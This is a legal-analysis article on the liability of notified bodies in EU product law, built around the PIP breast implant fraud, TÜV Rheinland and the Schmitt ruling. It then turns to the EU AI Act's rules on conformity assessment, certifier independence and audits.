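# Liability and independence of notified bodies under the EU AI Act

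## Private certifiers in EU product law and the PIP implant fraud (1985 to 2010)

Notified bodies are organisations, mostly private companies, that manufacturers pay to check certain products against EU law before sale. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, notified bodies certify some high-risk AI systems, the category with the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. The Act leaves open who is liable to a person injured by such a system if the notified body checked it carelessly.

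The leading cases on that question concern breast implants. For most of the 2000s, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with industrial silicone while it held valid certificates from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland issued them under a system of product regulation that dates from 1985 and that the AI Act still broadly follows.

### The New Approach and its successor

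Until the mid-1980s the European Community tried to harmonise product rules by writing the technical detail into legislation, one type of product at a time, which was slow. Under the New Approach of 1985, legislators set only "essential requirements", broad statements of the safety and performance a product must achieve, and the European standardisation bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) supply the detail in harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a product following it meets the essential requirements. Manufacturers may prove conformity some other way, but in practice most choose the standard, according to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*.

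The manufacturer affixes the CE marking itself, although the marking looks like an official seal. By doing so, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the EU rules that apply to it, and the product can then be sold throughout the EU. The product must pass a conformity assessment before it is marked. For low-risk products, the manufacturer carries out this assessment itself, a procedure called internal control. For riskier products, the assessment must involve a notified body, so called because a member state designates it and notifies the Commission.

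Public authorities kept a basic monitoring role and could step in once a product was on the market, according to *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), a report on the PIP affair by AFSSAPS, then France's medical device regulator. The agency contrasted this with medicines, where EU law harmonises the rules completely.

In 2008 the EU overhauled the scheme under the name New Legislative Framework but kept the basic division of labour. The reform added common rules on accreditation and market surveillance, and model clauses on notified bodies for use in later product laws such as the AI Act. PIP's implants, however, came under an older New Approach law, the Medical Devices Directive of 1993.

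### Who appoints the certifier and who pays

A national authority designates and supervises each notified body, and the manufacturer chooses which one to use. Under the Directive, it could choose any body in Europe qualified for its kind of product. PIP, a French company, chose a German one. In *Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) silicone breast implants*, his review of how the UK authorities had handled the affair, the British health minister Earl Howe (2012) described notified bodies as private organisations that the state designates and manufacturers commission.

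That arrangement gives the notified body a conflict of interest. Its client wants a certificate quickly and with little difficulty, and a body that refuses one or inspects the factory unannounced may lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor. Patients gain most from a strict audit, but they neither choose nor pay the auditor, and few will know its name. AFSSAPS also noted that the notified body addressed its audit reports to the manufacturer, and that the Directive did not require it to send them automatically to the authorities. This does not prove that any particular audit was lax, and a notified body that audits poorly also risks its reputation and its designation.

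To limit the risk, the Directive set minimum conditions for notified bodies. They had to be independent and have enough qualified scientific staff. They also had to carry liability insurance, unless the state covered their liability under national law or carried out the checks itself.

### Fault-based and strict liability

The prospect of paying damages could also act as a check on the certifier, though much depends on the type of liability. Under fault-based liability, the injured person must show that the defendant acted wrongly, for example negligently, and that this caused the harm. If she had no contract with the defendant, she usually must also show that the defendant's duty was meant to protect people like her. Under strict liability, she does not have to prove fault. The Product Liability Directive of 1985, which governed claims over defective products throughout the PIP years, made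 the producer liable if the claimant proved the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The producer had a few defences, but could not avoid liability merely by showing that it had taken ordinary care.

A notified body does not produce the goods it certifies, so a claim against it has to rest on fault. This hardly matters while the manufacturer is solvent, because the manufacturer is easier to sue. Once the manufacturer is insolvent, a judgment against it may be worth almost nothing, and the certifier becomes a more attractive defendant because it had access to the factory, approved what it found there, and has insurance. The law was not designed for such claims. In *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance*, Van Leeuwen (2014) observed that the PIP litigation showed how hard it is to connect pre-sale checks with liability for defective products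 after sale.

### What TÜV Rheinland had to check

Jean-Claude Mas founded PIP in 1991. To sell implants in the EU under the procedure it chose, the company needed a notified body to carry out the three tasks in Annex II of the Medical Devices Directive, which the Court of Justice of the European Union set out in *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017):

- **Quality system.** The notified body assessed whether the manufacturer's procedures, from design to final inspection, would ensure that its products met the Directive. This included an inspection at the manufacturer's premises.
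- **Design dossier.** It examined the file describing the product's design, manufacture and performance, could ask for further tests or evidence, and issued a certificate if the design complied.
- **Surveillance.** After approval it inspected periodically to make sure that the manufacturer kept to the approved system. It also had the power to make unannounced visits and to run tests during them.

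Notified bodies mainly reviewed the manufacturer's quality system and design file. An auditor could complete the routine checks without cutting open an implant. The central dispute in the Schmitt case was whether circumstances could turn a notified body's power to do more into a duty.

TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system on 22 October 1997 and renewed the approval in October 2002, March 2004 and December 2007, according to the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). The certificate did not specifically cover silicone gel implants until June 1999. Systematic review of the design dossier began only after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class for medical devices in 2003. PIP submitted its silicone implant for design review on 25 February 2004 and received its certificate less than three weeks later, on 15 March, although AFSSAPS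 also recorded an audit in November 2003 that covered the technical file. TÜV issued a second design certificate in May 2009.

Counts of TÜV's visits to PIP differ, partly because they cover different periods. The Court of Justice, relying on the referring German court, gave eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced. According to the same account, TÜV never looked at PIP's business records in those years and never ordered a check of the implants themselves. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, reported thirteen checks between October 1997 and January 2010. The most detailed record, a list published by AFSSAPS, also has thirteen entries, but it starts with a pre-certification audit in October 1996. Nine of its entries fall between 1998 and 2008, one more than the Court's figure.

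Surveillance audits were supposed to take place about once a year, but those of November 2004, March 2006, September 2007 and February 2009 were sixteen to eighteen months apart. Every audit from certification onwards ended favourably for PIP. The last, from 25 to 27 January 2010, found the quality system compliant seven weeks before French inspectors discovered the fraud.

### The switch of gel

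The design that TÜV certified specified a medical silicone gel from the American manufacturer NuSil, but PIP mixed its own cheaper substitute. At least 90 per cent of the substitute was a silicone oil bought from distributors of industrial chemicals, and the ingredient meant to bind the mixture was a product that the electronics industry uses to protect components. The suppliers did not intend either material for medical use. Laboratories that analysed the gel for AFSSAPS found wide variation between batches and little or no cross-linking, the chemical bonding that holds a gel together. PIP had no written procedure for making the gel. From mid-2007 it also left out the layer in the implant's shell that reduces gel seepage.

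The start date of the switch is less certain. Mas told investigators in March 2010 that his company had "always" used its own gel in its smooth and textured models. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen put the decision at around 2000. According to the Cour de cassation, the French criminal investigation established that the switch began in October 2002, which is the best-supported date. It also fits the regulator's findings in 2001, when it asked PIP to send five implants and found only NuSil gel in them. The date matters for judging TÜV because no audit could have caught the substitution before it started. If October 2002 is right, the design certificates of 2004 and 2009 both described a gel that PIP had already stopped using in many of its implants.

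PIP concealed its use of industrial silicone mostly through paperwork. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that it kept its purchases of the silicone out of its business records and falsified invoices to suggest that it had bought the expected amount of medical gel. The later French litigation addressed how complete this concealment was and what PIP's records of gel purchases would have shown a careful auditor. PIP also continued to use genuine NuSil gel in some implants. Mas said that the choice of gel depended on the implant model, but AFSSAPS concluded that only an analysis of each individual implant could show with certainty what was in it.

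### How the fraud lasted until 2010

The US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's factory in May 2000 and sent a warning letter about manufacturing practice the next month. The French authorities knew nothing of this at the time. The French regulator's inspectors visited in June 2001. They found shortcomings in PIP's quality control of raw materials, and one batch in which the two components of the NuSil gel were in the wrong proportion. PIP suggested in its reply that this was a weighing error, and the inspectors closed the file in December.

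They did not return for more than eight years. In *Situation Update of the Controls Regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse Company* (2012), the summary of its report, AFSSAPS gave as one reason that TÜV was already carrying out the regulatory checks. TÜV did not forward its annual reports to the French agency. The British regulator relied on the certifier in much the same way. In April 2007 it raised concerns, through its German counterpart, about the quality and timeliness of PIP's reports on faulty implants. The answer in November was that TÜV had looked into the matter and PIP had improved. Howe saw no reason why the British regulator should have doubted this. That may be right, but it means that the authorities responsible for watching the market were themselves reassured by a certificate meant to inform it.

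Surgeons were the first to notice problems with PIP's silicone implants. They sent the French regulator 8 reports in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009, and most of those in the last two years concerned ruptures. One surgeon who wrote in November 2008 got no answer until March 2010. In November 2009, the regulator received photographs from an informant showing containers of raw material that did not come from NuSil, one with PIP's name on the label. The regulator summoned the company in December and found that its answers did not make sense. It sent one inspector and a device specialist to the factory on 16 March 2010, and they discovered the fraud on the second day.

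AFSSAPS recorded that it gave PIP five days' notice of this inspection because it did not yet suspect fraud. Howe called the inspection unannounced, but AFSSAPS's account is preferable because it carried out the inspection. That an announced visit exposed PIP complicates the criticism that TÜV should have come without warning. But the AFSSAPS inspector had received a photograph of the industrial oil containers the day before, and so had some idea of what to look for. As far as the published record shows, TÜV's auditors had no such photograph. AFSSAPS doubted that even a surprise inspection would have exposed so elaborate a fraud, but it had some interest in thinking so, because it had itself inspected PIP in 2001 and then stayed away.

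The two official inquiries reached different conclusions about the certification system. Howe thought it basically sound, reasoning that PIP changed the gel after obtaining approval, so no testing before sale would have stopped it. That argument is fair for design approval but weaker for surveillance, which existed to check what the manufacturer did afterwards. AFSSAPS judged the system "not sufficient", in particular the role and control of notified bodies, and called for unannounced audits at a mandatory frequency.

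### The collapse of PIP and the women left with a claim

After the inspection, TÜV suspended the certificate for the silicone implants on 26 March 2010, the French regulator halted their sale and use on 29 March, and PIP went into liquidation on 30 March. TÜV withdrew the company's remaining certificates on 6 April. A French court later convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

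By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants with defective gel, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The newspaper reported that about 30,000 women in France were affected and that more than 18,000 of them had their implants removed. It attributed the often-cited figure of 400,000 women worldwide to a lawyer for the victims, though Verbruggen and van Leeuwen also write of hundreds of thousands. Tests found that the gel was an irritant but did not establish a particular cancer risk. In December 2011 the French government recommended that women have the implants removed as a precaution, while the British regulator advised against routine removal in women without symptoms. Many women could not find out whether PIP had made their implants, because national registers were inadequate.

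With PIP bankrupt, women sued its insurer Allianz, the surgeons and clinics that had fitted the implants, and public health agencies. Among other obstacles, they faced disputes over jurisdiction, missing evidence and defendants who could not pay. In Germany and France, some sued TÜV Rheinland. They were not party to its contract with PIP. They would have to prove first that its duties under the Directive were owed to them, and then that it had been at fault.

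## The Schmitt ruling and the German and French judgments on TÜV Rheinland (2013 to 2024)

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany on 1 December 2008 and had them removed in 2012 on medical advice. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 for pain and suffering and asked for a declaration that it must also cover any later financial loss. She argued that TÜV's auditors would have noticed the wrong silicone if they had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

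### How the German courts first dealt with the claim

The regional court in Frankenthal dismissed the claim in March 2013. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, it found that Schmitt had not shown any damage to her health, since a mere risk of rupture did not count as harm. She had not had the removed implants tested, so she could not show that they contained industrial gel. The court also found that TÜV had no duty to make unannounced visits or examine implants.

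She appealed to the higher regional court in Zweibrücken, where German law offered her two routes. One was the "contract with protective effect for third parties", a doctrine that lets an outsider claim damages for breach of someone else's contract if the parties' interests justify extending its protection to the outsider. The other was section 823(2) of the Civil Code, which gives damages for the culpable breach of a protective law (Schutzgesetz). A statutory rule is a protective law if at least one of its purposes is to protect individuals against a particular kind of harm. An incidental benefit to individuals is not enough.

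In January 2014 the Zweibrücken court rejected both routes to liability because, in its view, certification served only to get PIP's products onto the market and not to protect patients. It added that TÜV was not at fault anyway, because regular announced visits were sufficient as long as nothing suggested improper production.

Both routes depended on the purpose of the Medical Devices Directive, so Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (Federal Court of Justice), put three questions to the EU Court of Justice in April 2015. It first asked whether a notified body acts to protect all potential patients and can therefore have "direct and unrestricted liability" to them for culpable breaches. It also asked whether the body must examine devices, read business records or make unannounced visits, generally or at least when there is cause.

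### The ruling of 16 February 2017 (C-219/15)

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) identifies some specific duties of notified bodies, such as routine inspections (paragraph 39). Annex II of the Directive imposes no general obligation to inspect unannounced, examine devices or read business records (paragraph 40), but a notified body may take these steps where necessary (paragraphs 42 and 43).

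Several parties argued that using these powers was entirely optional. The Court agreed that notified bodies need some discretion, but held that unlimited discretion would leave their duties without effect (paragraph 45). A body that could ignore evidence of a non-compliant device could not do its job, which includes suspending or withdrawing certificates that are no longer justified. The Court therefore held that notified bodies have a general obligation to act "with all due diligence" (paragraph 46) and a duty to be alert (paragraph 47). If there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations (paragraph 48).

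On the first question, the Court held that the notified body's involvement is meant to protect the end users of medical devices (paragraphs 50 to 53 and 60). This contradicted the Zweibrücken court. But the Court held that this purpose alone does not give those users a right to damages under EU law. It relied on *Paul* (C-222/02), a 2004 case in which bank depositors had sought damages for inadequate banking supervision. There it had held that a directive may impose supervisory duties, and may aim to protect injured parties, without giving those parties rights when the supervisor fails, especially if the directive does not expressly grant such rights (paragraph 55). The Medical Devices Directive contained nothing on how notified bodies might incur civil liability (paragraph 56). It did require them to carry liability insurance, but the Court found this insufficient because the Directive gave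 no further detail about the requirement (paragraph 57).

National law therefore decides when a notified body is liable, subject to the principles of equivalence and effectiveness (paragraph 59). Equivalence means a member state may not treat claims connected with EU law less favourably than similar domestic claims. Effectiveness means its rules may not make such claims practically impossible or excessively difficult. The Product Liability Directive did not prevent this, because it allows national liability on other grounds, such as fault (paragraph 58).

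### Objections to the reasoning

Norbert Reich, a scholar of EU private law, had argued before the ruling that *Paul* should not apply to notified bodies. He thought that making banking supervisors liable would have worked against the main aim of the banking legislation, a single licence for credit institutions across the EU. The Medical Devices Directive, however, listed the protection of patients as one of its objectives. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report that Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston also rejected the German government's analogy with *Paul* in her advisory opinion in the case, *Conclusions de l'avocat général* (2016).

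Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's own criticism is that the Court applied only half of *Paul*. In that case, the Court had asked whether the directive expressly granted a right, and then whether the legislation needed harmonised liability rules to work. In *Schmitt* it stopped after the first step, so it never examined whether a system that replaces public approval with private certification can work if the certifier is not answerable to the people it is supposed to protect. They find the resulting split between a duty to protect and a right to sue somewhat artificial. They also ask why the principles of equivalence and effectiveness apply at all, since these normally safeguard rights conferred by EU law, and the Court had just denied that such a right existed.

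That last objection seems logically right, but the refusal to create a right to damages is easier to defend. Such a right needs rules on fault, proof, causation and time limits, and the Court would have had to invent them and apply them to years of past certificates. Ireland was worried enough about this to ask the Court to limit the ruling's effect in time (paragraph 61). When legislators replaced the Directive in April 2017, after PIP, they again left out rules on notified bodies' liability in private law. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen suggest that the Court may have expected its finding on protective purpose to be enough for the German judges. German judges did find it enough in 2020, but too late to help Schmitt.

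### Germany: no breach in 2017, a protective law in 2020

Schmitt lost on the facts. The Bundesgerichtshof's final judgment of 22 June 2017, *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), held that TÜV had no reason before December 2008 to do more than it did. The judges were bound by the appeal court's finding, which Schmitt had not challenged, that PIP switched over its production before each inspection and showed the auditors only paperwork for the approved silicone.

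Schmitt cited several warning signs, but the court rejected them all. An American warning about PIP concerned saline implants, and TÜV had learned of it only in 2011. Schmitt replied that the warning had been on the American regulator's website since 2001, but this was a new factual claim, which the court could not consider at that stage. A British report of December 2000 dealt with alternative fillings such as soya oil, not with PIP's reliability. Schmitt had also filed a report by the French regulator in the lower courts, but she had not explained what in it supported her case and so had not met her burden of presenting the facts.

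She also argued that any auditor should have been suspicious, because silicone implants were dangerous and the gel could easily be swapped unnoticed. The Bundesgerichtshof held that an abstract danger does not require special checks, even for devices in the highest risk class. Because it found no breach, it did not decide whether a patient could ever sue a notified body under German law.

It had to answer that question on 27 February 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer. The insurer wanted €50,287.15 from TÜV for replacement operations on 26 insured women, and a declaration covering future costs. The appeal court in Nuremberg had dismissed the claim on legal grounds without examining TÜV's conduct, so the higher court had to assume for the purposes of the appeal that TÜV had breached its duties.

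The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020; BGHZ 225, 23) rejects the claim that TÜV was liable to patients under its contract with PIP. PIP had hired TÜV to gain access to the market, and the court did not infer from that contract an intention to protect patients. German courts sometimes extend an expert's contractual liability to third parties, for instance when a client orders a valuation to show to a buyer. But the women had not chosen their implants because of TÜV, whose work they could not see. The court also considered the CE marking a legal condition for sale rather than a special seal of quality.

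The tort argument succeeded. The German statute on medical devices addressed its CE marking rule to manufacturers, but it also incorporated by reference the notified body's duties under Annex II. The Court of Justice had held that those duties serve to protect patients. The notified body had to be independent of its client, and it could suspend or withdraw certificates much as a public authority could. The Bundesgerichtshof concluded that these rules together are a protective law.

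German courts also ask whether a damages claim makes sense within the liability system as a whole. The judges conceded that a manufacturer's insolvency is not in itself a reason to make someone else pay. But a state authority that carelessly approves a medicine can face at least subsidiary liability, and they reasoned that a private body doing similar work should not be largely exempt. They also argued that if only the manufacturer could sue, a notified body would risk damages for being too strict but not for being too lax. This argument about incentives is probably the strongest in the judgment, because it does not depend on anything specific to breast implants.

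The case went back to Nuremberg for findings on whether TÜV had breached its duties and caused the costs. The insurer alleged that there had been irregularities in PIP's quality control since 1996, and that TÜV had failed to respond to deviations found in 2001 and between 2004 and 2007. TÜV denied both allegations. The 2020 judgment established that a notified body can be liable to patients in German tort law, but it did not decide whether TÜV was liable.

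### France: from Toulon to the Cour de cassation

Article 1240 of the French Civil Code (formerly 1382) makes anyone whose fault causes damage liable for it, so claimants suing in France did not have to find a protective law. In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to 1,599 women from Brazil, France and the United Kingdom and to six distributors, and awarded them interim damages of about €3,000 each. It reasoned that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had used its powers more effectively. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, the court also relied on an American finding in 2000 that PIP was using industrial silicone. That ground was weak, since the American warning concerned saline implants and came before PIP changed its gel.

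The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the judgment in July 2015 for much the same reasons as the court in Zweibrücken: the Directive did not require TÜV to examine implants, nothing had indicated a need for extra checks, and the fraud was too sophisticated to detect. In January 2017 the Toulon court held TÜV liable again, in an action by more than 20,000 women from 14 countries, without mentioning the Aix judgment.

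In October 2018 the Cour de cassation quashed the 2015 judgment and sent that case to the Paris Court of Appeal. It interpreted Schmitt to mean that, where there are signs of non-compliance, a notified body must examine the devices or the records of raw material purchases, or visit unannounced. This rule was more concrete than the one the Court of Justice had stated.

Both appeal courts then found TÜV at fault in 2021. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), a press release on its rulings of 11 February, calls them the first finding of liability against TÜV by an appeal court. The court admitted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents did not show that they had the certified model. The Cour d'appel de Paris followed in May and awarded interim payments of €3,000 or €6,000, depending on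 what each woman had claimed.

The Aix and Paris courts disagreed about when TÜV's liability began. The Aix court held that TÜV's failings had allowed PIP to put the CE marking on its implants from April 2001, while the Paris court held TÜV liable only from 1 September 2006.

### The missing gel orders

The most important evidence came from the French criminal investigation. As the Cour de cassation recounted in its judgment of 25 May 2023 on the Aix case, PIP's purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought none, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP removed its purchases of unauthorised gel from its purchasing database but did not falsify the entries for NuSil, so the shortfall remained visible. This finding is hard to reconcile with the earlier account of invoices faked to show the expected amount of medical gel, and it is better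 supported.

TÜV's main defence was that it had no duty to examine PIP's business records. Under Schmitt, a notified body need not do so unless there are signs of non-compliance, and here the sign was in the records themselves. The French courts avoided this circularity by looking at what the auditors had done. The auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department during the audits between November 2004 and February 2009. Auditors also told criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of a surveillance audit. The question was therefore whether they should have noticed a sign of non-compliance in records they already had.

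TÜV also argued that the check would have been complicated. PIP used many raw materials, including seven other silicone gels from NuSil. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much the year's implants required, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. Auditors work by sampling, and a sample of orders does not easily reveal orders that were never placed. The 2017 Regulation that replaced the Directive gives this argument some support. It expressly requires notified bodies to check that quantities of raw material match the number of finished products, so legislators evidently thought the duty worth stating.

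The argument is weaker because PIP did not just buy too little of the only approved gel. It ordered none in 2004, after two years of reduced purchases, and the audit took place on 24 to 26 November that year. PIP might have been using existing stock, but an auditor could have asked to see it, or asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered. The Aix judges called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, and the Cour de cassation upheld their decision.

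They also held that such a visit would necessarily have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew an audit was coming. TÜV objected in the Paris case that this was unsupported, and the French regulator had doubted that a surprise inspection would have worked. But the regulator's doubt was general, while the courts had findings about how PIP organised the concealment.

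### Auditors who played down what they found

The Paris case added evidence from the auditors' own reports. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), also of 25 May, these reports repeatedly recorded significant departures from the approved quality system, including in sterilisation and in the handling of complaints and of incidents that had harmed patients. The auditors had also been unable to run checks on a complaints database that PIP set up in February 2006.

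Most of the auditors came from TÜV Rheinland France, a sister company and subcontractor of the German notified body. They signed all but one of the final reports. The Paris appeal court found that they had played down the importance of the deviations and recommended that PIP keep its certification. It also found that the French company had grown steadily closer to PIP, with which it had done business since 1997. The French company managed PIP's commercial relations with the notified body and even set the notified body's fee. TÜV replied that PIP had corrected the deviations and that most of the evidence of closeness dated from after September 2006. The Cour de cassation nevertheless upheld the liability of both companies.

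It also upheld damages for women outside the EU, many of them in Venezuela. TÜV had argued that the CE marking gives access only to the European market. The judges accepted that the marking inspires confidence in users elsewhere, and that sales abroad would have stopped in 2006 if TÜV had acted. They approved separate awards for anxiety and for the distress of learning about the fraud.

The Cour de cassation found that both appeal courts had contradicted themselves on the starting date. The Aix court had blamed TÜV for CE markings from April 2001, although it found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The Paris court had started in September 2006, although it found that the gel orders were already suspicious before then. Together, the two judgments point to the audit of November 2004 as the starting date. If the court in Lyon, which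 received both cases, adopts that date, women who received their implants earlier will find it hard to blame TÜV for them.

The ruling in the Aix case left the findings of fault in place but overturned the order to pay compensation, so the Lyon court had to consider compensation afresh. The other ruling left the Paris judgment in place except on one point concerning a single distributor.

### Why the results differed

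German and French law differ on two relevant points, but neither decided Schmitt's case, because the German judges found no breach and never reached them. First, German claimants, unlike French ones, had to show that the certifier's duties were a protective law. Second, French law lets someone outside a contract rely in tort on a breach of it that has harmed her, whereas the Bundesgerichtshof refused to extend PIP's contract with TÜV to patients. Since 2020 the first difference has largely disappeared for medical devices of the highest class.

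The courts disagreed somewhat about the standard itself. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence thought that the duty of vigilance was stronger for products suspected of being risky, while the Bundesgerichtshof held that a product's abstract danger triggers no additional duties. But the Cour de cassation relied on the gel orders, which are evidence about one manufacturer. A German court could treat them as a sign of non-compliance without departing from the Bundesgerichtshof's 2017 judgment.

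The French and German judgments differed mostly because the courts had different evidence. The French judges had the purchasing data and the auditors' statements to criminal investigators, while the German judges had a finding that PIP showed TÜV only clean paperwork. Procedural rules also kept out much of what Schmitt later tried to add. She was right to point to PIP's purchasing records, but she lacked the figures to show what was missing from them.

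Schmitt received her implants more than two years after September 2006, the later of the two dates from which French courts found TÜV at fault. Even with those findings, she might still have lost in Germany, because the Frankenthal court wanted proof that her own implants contained industrial gel. In France, TÜV objected that only some of PIP's implants contained it, but the Cour de cassation allowed compensation for the anxiety of not knowing which ones did.

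## The AI Act's rules on assessment, independence and insurance (2021 to 2026)

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, between the Aix and Paris appeal judgments against TÜV Rheinland. The Act adopted product law's system of notified bodies with few changes and became law in 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems and changed which bodies may certify AI inside products, but left the rules on certifiers' independence and insurance unchanged.

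### Which systems need a notified body

A system is high-risk under the Act if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive areas such as biometrics, education and employment, or if it belongs to a product that other EU law subjects to outside assessment. Article 43, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest changes, assigns each group an assessment procedure.

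Biometrics is the only category in Annex III that can require a notified body. It covers identifying people at a distance, sorting them by biometric traits and recognising their emotions. A company that sells face-identification software to stadiums must use a notified body if no harmonised standards cover the Act's requirements. If such standards exist and the company applies them in full, it may choose internal control instead. "Common specifications", which the Commission can adopt if standards are not available, have the same effect. If the software is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

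A company that sells software for ranking job applicants never needs a notified body. Recruitment is also on the Annex III list, but for everything there except biometrics the Act prescribes internal control, with or without standards. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects therefore has no certifier to sue. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that internal control is also a one-off check. A notified body, by contrast, has to keep auditing the provider's quality system.

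The amount of biometric work notified bodies get therefore depends on the standards, which are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard was published in October 2026, but it covers the provider's quality management. The choice in Article 43 depends on standards for the system itself, such as its data, accuracy and human oversight, and these are still in development. For now, the stadium company would therefore have to use a notified body.

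AI in products such as medical devices and lifts follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and the body that assesses the product also assesses the AI. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps that option if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The Omnibus removed machinery from this group of products, and machinery law governs its AI instead.

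Jacobs and colleagues, who work for the German Accreditation Body, criticise this reliance on older product laws because some of the procedures examine the product but not the organisation behind it. That is poorly suited to a system whose behaviour may change in use. They welcomed the Commission's plan to add a quality-system assessment through the Omnibus, but warned that the same proposal would remove the certifier's powers to test the AI itself. The final text includes both the assessment and the testing powers. Their objection about custom-made medical devices still stands. Most of these devices need no outside assessment, so AI in them is not high-risk under this route, even where a wrong diagnosis could kill the patient.

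### What the certifier examines

The European Commission's online text of *Annex VII* sets out the procedure for the stadium company. The procedure has the same three parts as TÜV's work for PIP. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another. The declaration makes it harder to shop around for a lenient certifier, at least with an unchanged application.

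The notified body first assesses the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI. It then examines the technical documentation for the particular AI system. Where relevant and necessary, it gets full access to the data used to train and test the system, remotely if appropriate. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

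A notified body may get access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numerical values set in training), only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means, and it must give reasons for its request. The 2021 proposal provided for access to the source code instead and did not require the body to try other means first. Parameters are more useful than source code for examining a machine-learning system, so the final text gives the body access to better evidence, but it also gives a reluctant provider more grounds for refusing.

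If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate. If not, it must refuse and explain why. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they need a new assessment.

After certification, the notified body carries out "periodic audits", but Annex VII does not say how often. The provider must let the body into the premises where the system is designed, developed and tested, and the body may run extra tests as part of an audit. The body sends its audit report to the provider, an arrangement that AFSSAPS had criticised after the PIP scandal. The AI Act improves on this slightly by letting the notifying authority demand any relevant documents, but the authority receives them only if it asks.

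Annex VII does not mention unannounced visits, whereas the 1993 Medical Devices Directive expressly gave TÜV the power to make them. The Medical Devices Regulation, which replaced the Directive in 2017, made them compulsory. As adopted, it requires surveillance audits at least once a year and an unannounced audit at least once every five years, during which the body must test samples of the product.

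An AI certifier could still reserve the right in its contract to make unannounced visits, and Annex VII does not entitle the provider to notice. A court might also extend *Schmitt* and hold that warning signs oblige the certifier to visit unannounced. But the Court of Justice derived that duty partly from powers the Directive spelled out, so the argument would be harder under the AI Act.

Surprise visits may matter less for software than they did for silicone gel. The closest equivalent to PIP's switch of gel would be a provider that shows its auditors one version of a model and sells another. The best way to detect this would be to test the version customers use, without warning. Annex VII allows extra tests during audits but does not require them to cover the version in use.

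### Independence, clause by clause

The independence rules are in paragraphs 4 to 6 of the European Commission's *Article 31*, the consolidated text of the requirements for notified bodies.

Paragraph 4 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system, which could include an importer or a distributor. The body must also be independent of the provider's competitors, because a certifier with ties to a rival might delay the certificate or learn trade secrets. It may still use assessed systems that it needs for its own operations.

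Paragraph 5 bars the body, its top management and its assessment staff from being directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and from representing anyone who is. The ban also covers systems that the body does not assess. The same people must also avoid any activity that might conflict with their independence of judgement, "in particular" consultancy. Legislators added this paragraph, including the ban on consultancy, after the 2021 proposal.

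Paragraph 6 is about organisation. The body must document and apply procedures that safeguard impartiality throughout its structure, staff and assessments.

These rules leave a gap where a certifier belongs to a larger group. Suppose a notified body certifies the stadium company's software while a sister company earns large fees for advising the stadium company on how to comply with the Act. Paragraph 5 covers the body, its management and its staff, but not other companies in its group. Paragraph 7, on confidentiality, mentions subsidiaries, subcontractors and "any associated body", which suggests that the drafters knew how to include such companies when they wanted to. Read literally, the rules allow the sister company to give its advice.

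On a stricter reading, a body whose parent depends heavily on the provider's money is arguably not "independent of the provider" under paragraph 4, whichever company sends the invoice, and its impartiality procedures under paragraph 6 should at least identify the risk. This reading fits the purpose of the rules better, but it relies on general wording, and the body could reasonably reply that the Act's specific ban on consultancy does not cover this case. The 2017 Medical Devices Regulation avoids the problem by requiring a notified body to ensure that the activities of associated bodies, including its owners, do not affect its impartiality.

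Technical standards for certifiers may partly fill the gap. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies working under Annex VII. That standard requires certifiers to ensure that related companies do not compromise their impartiality. It bars people who manage or decide on certification from a related company's consultancy work, but does not forbid the related company from advising the client.

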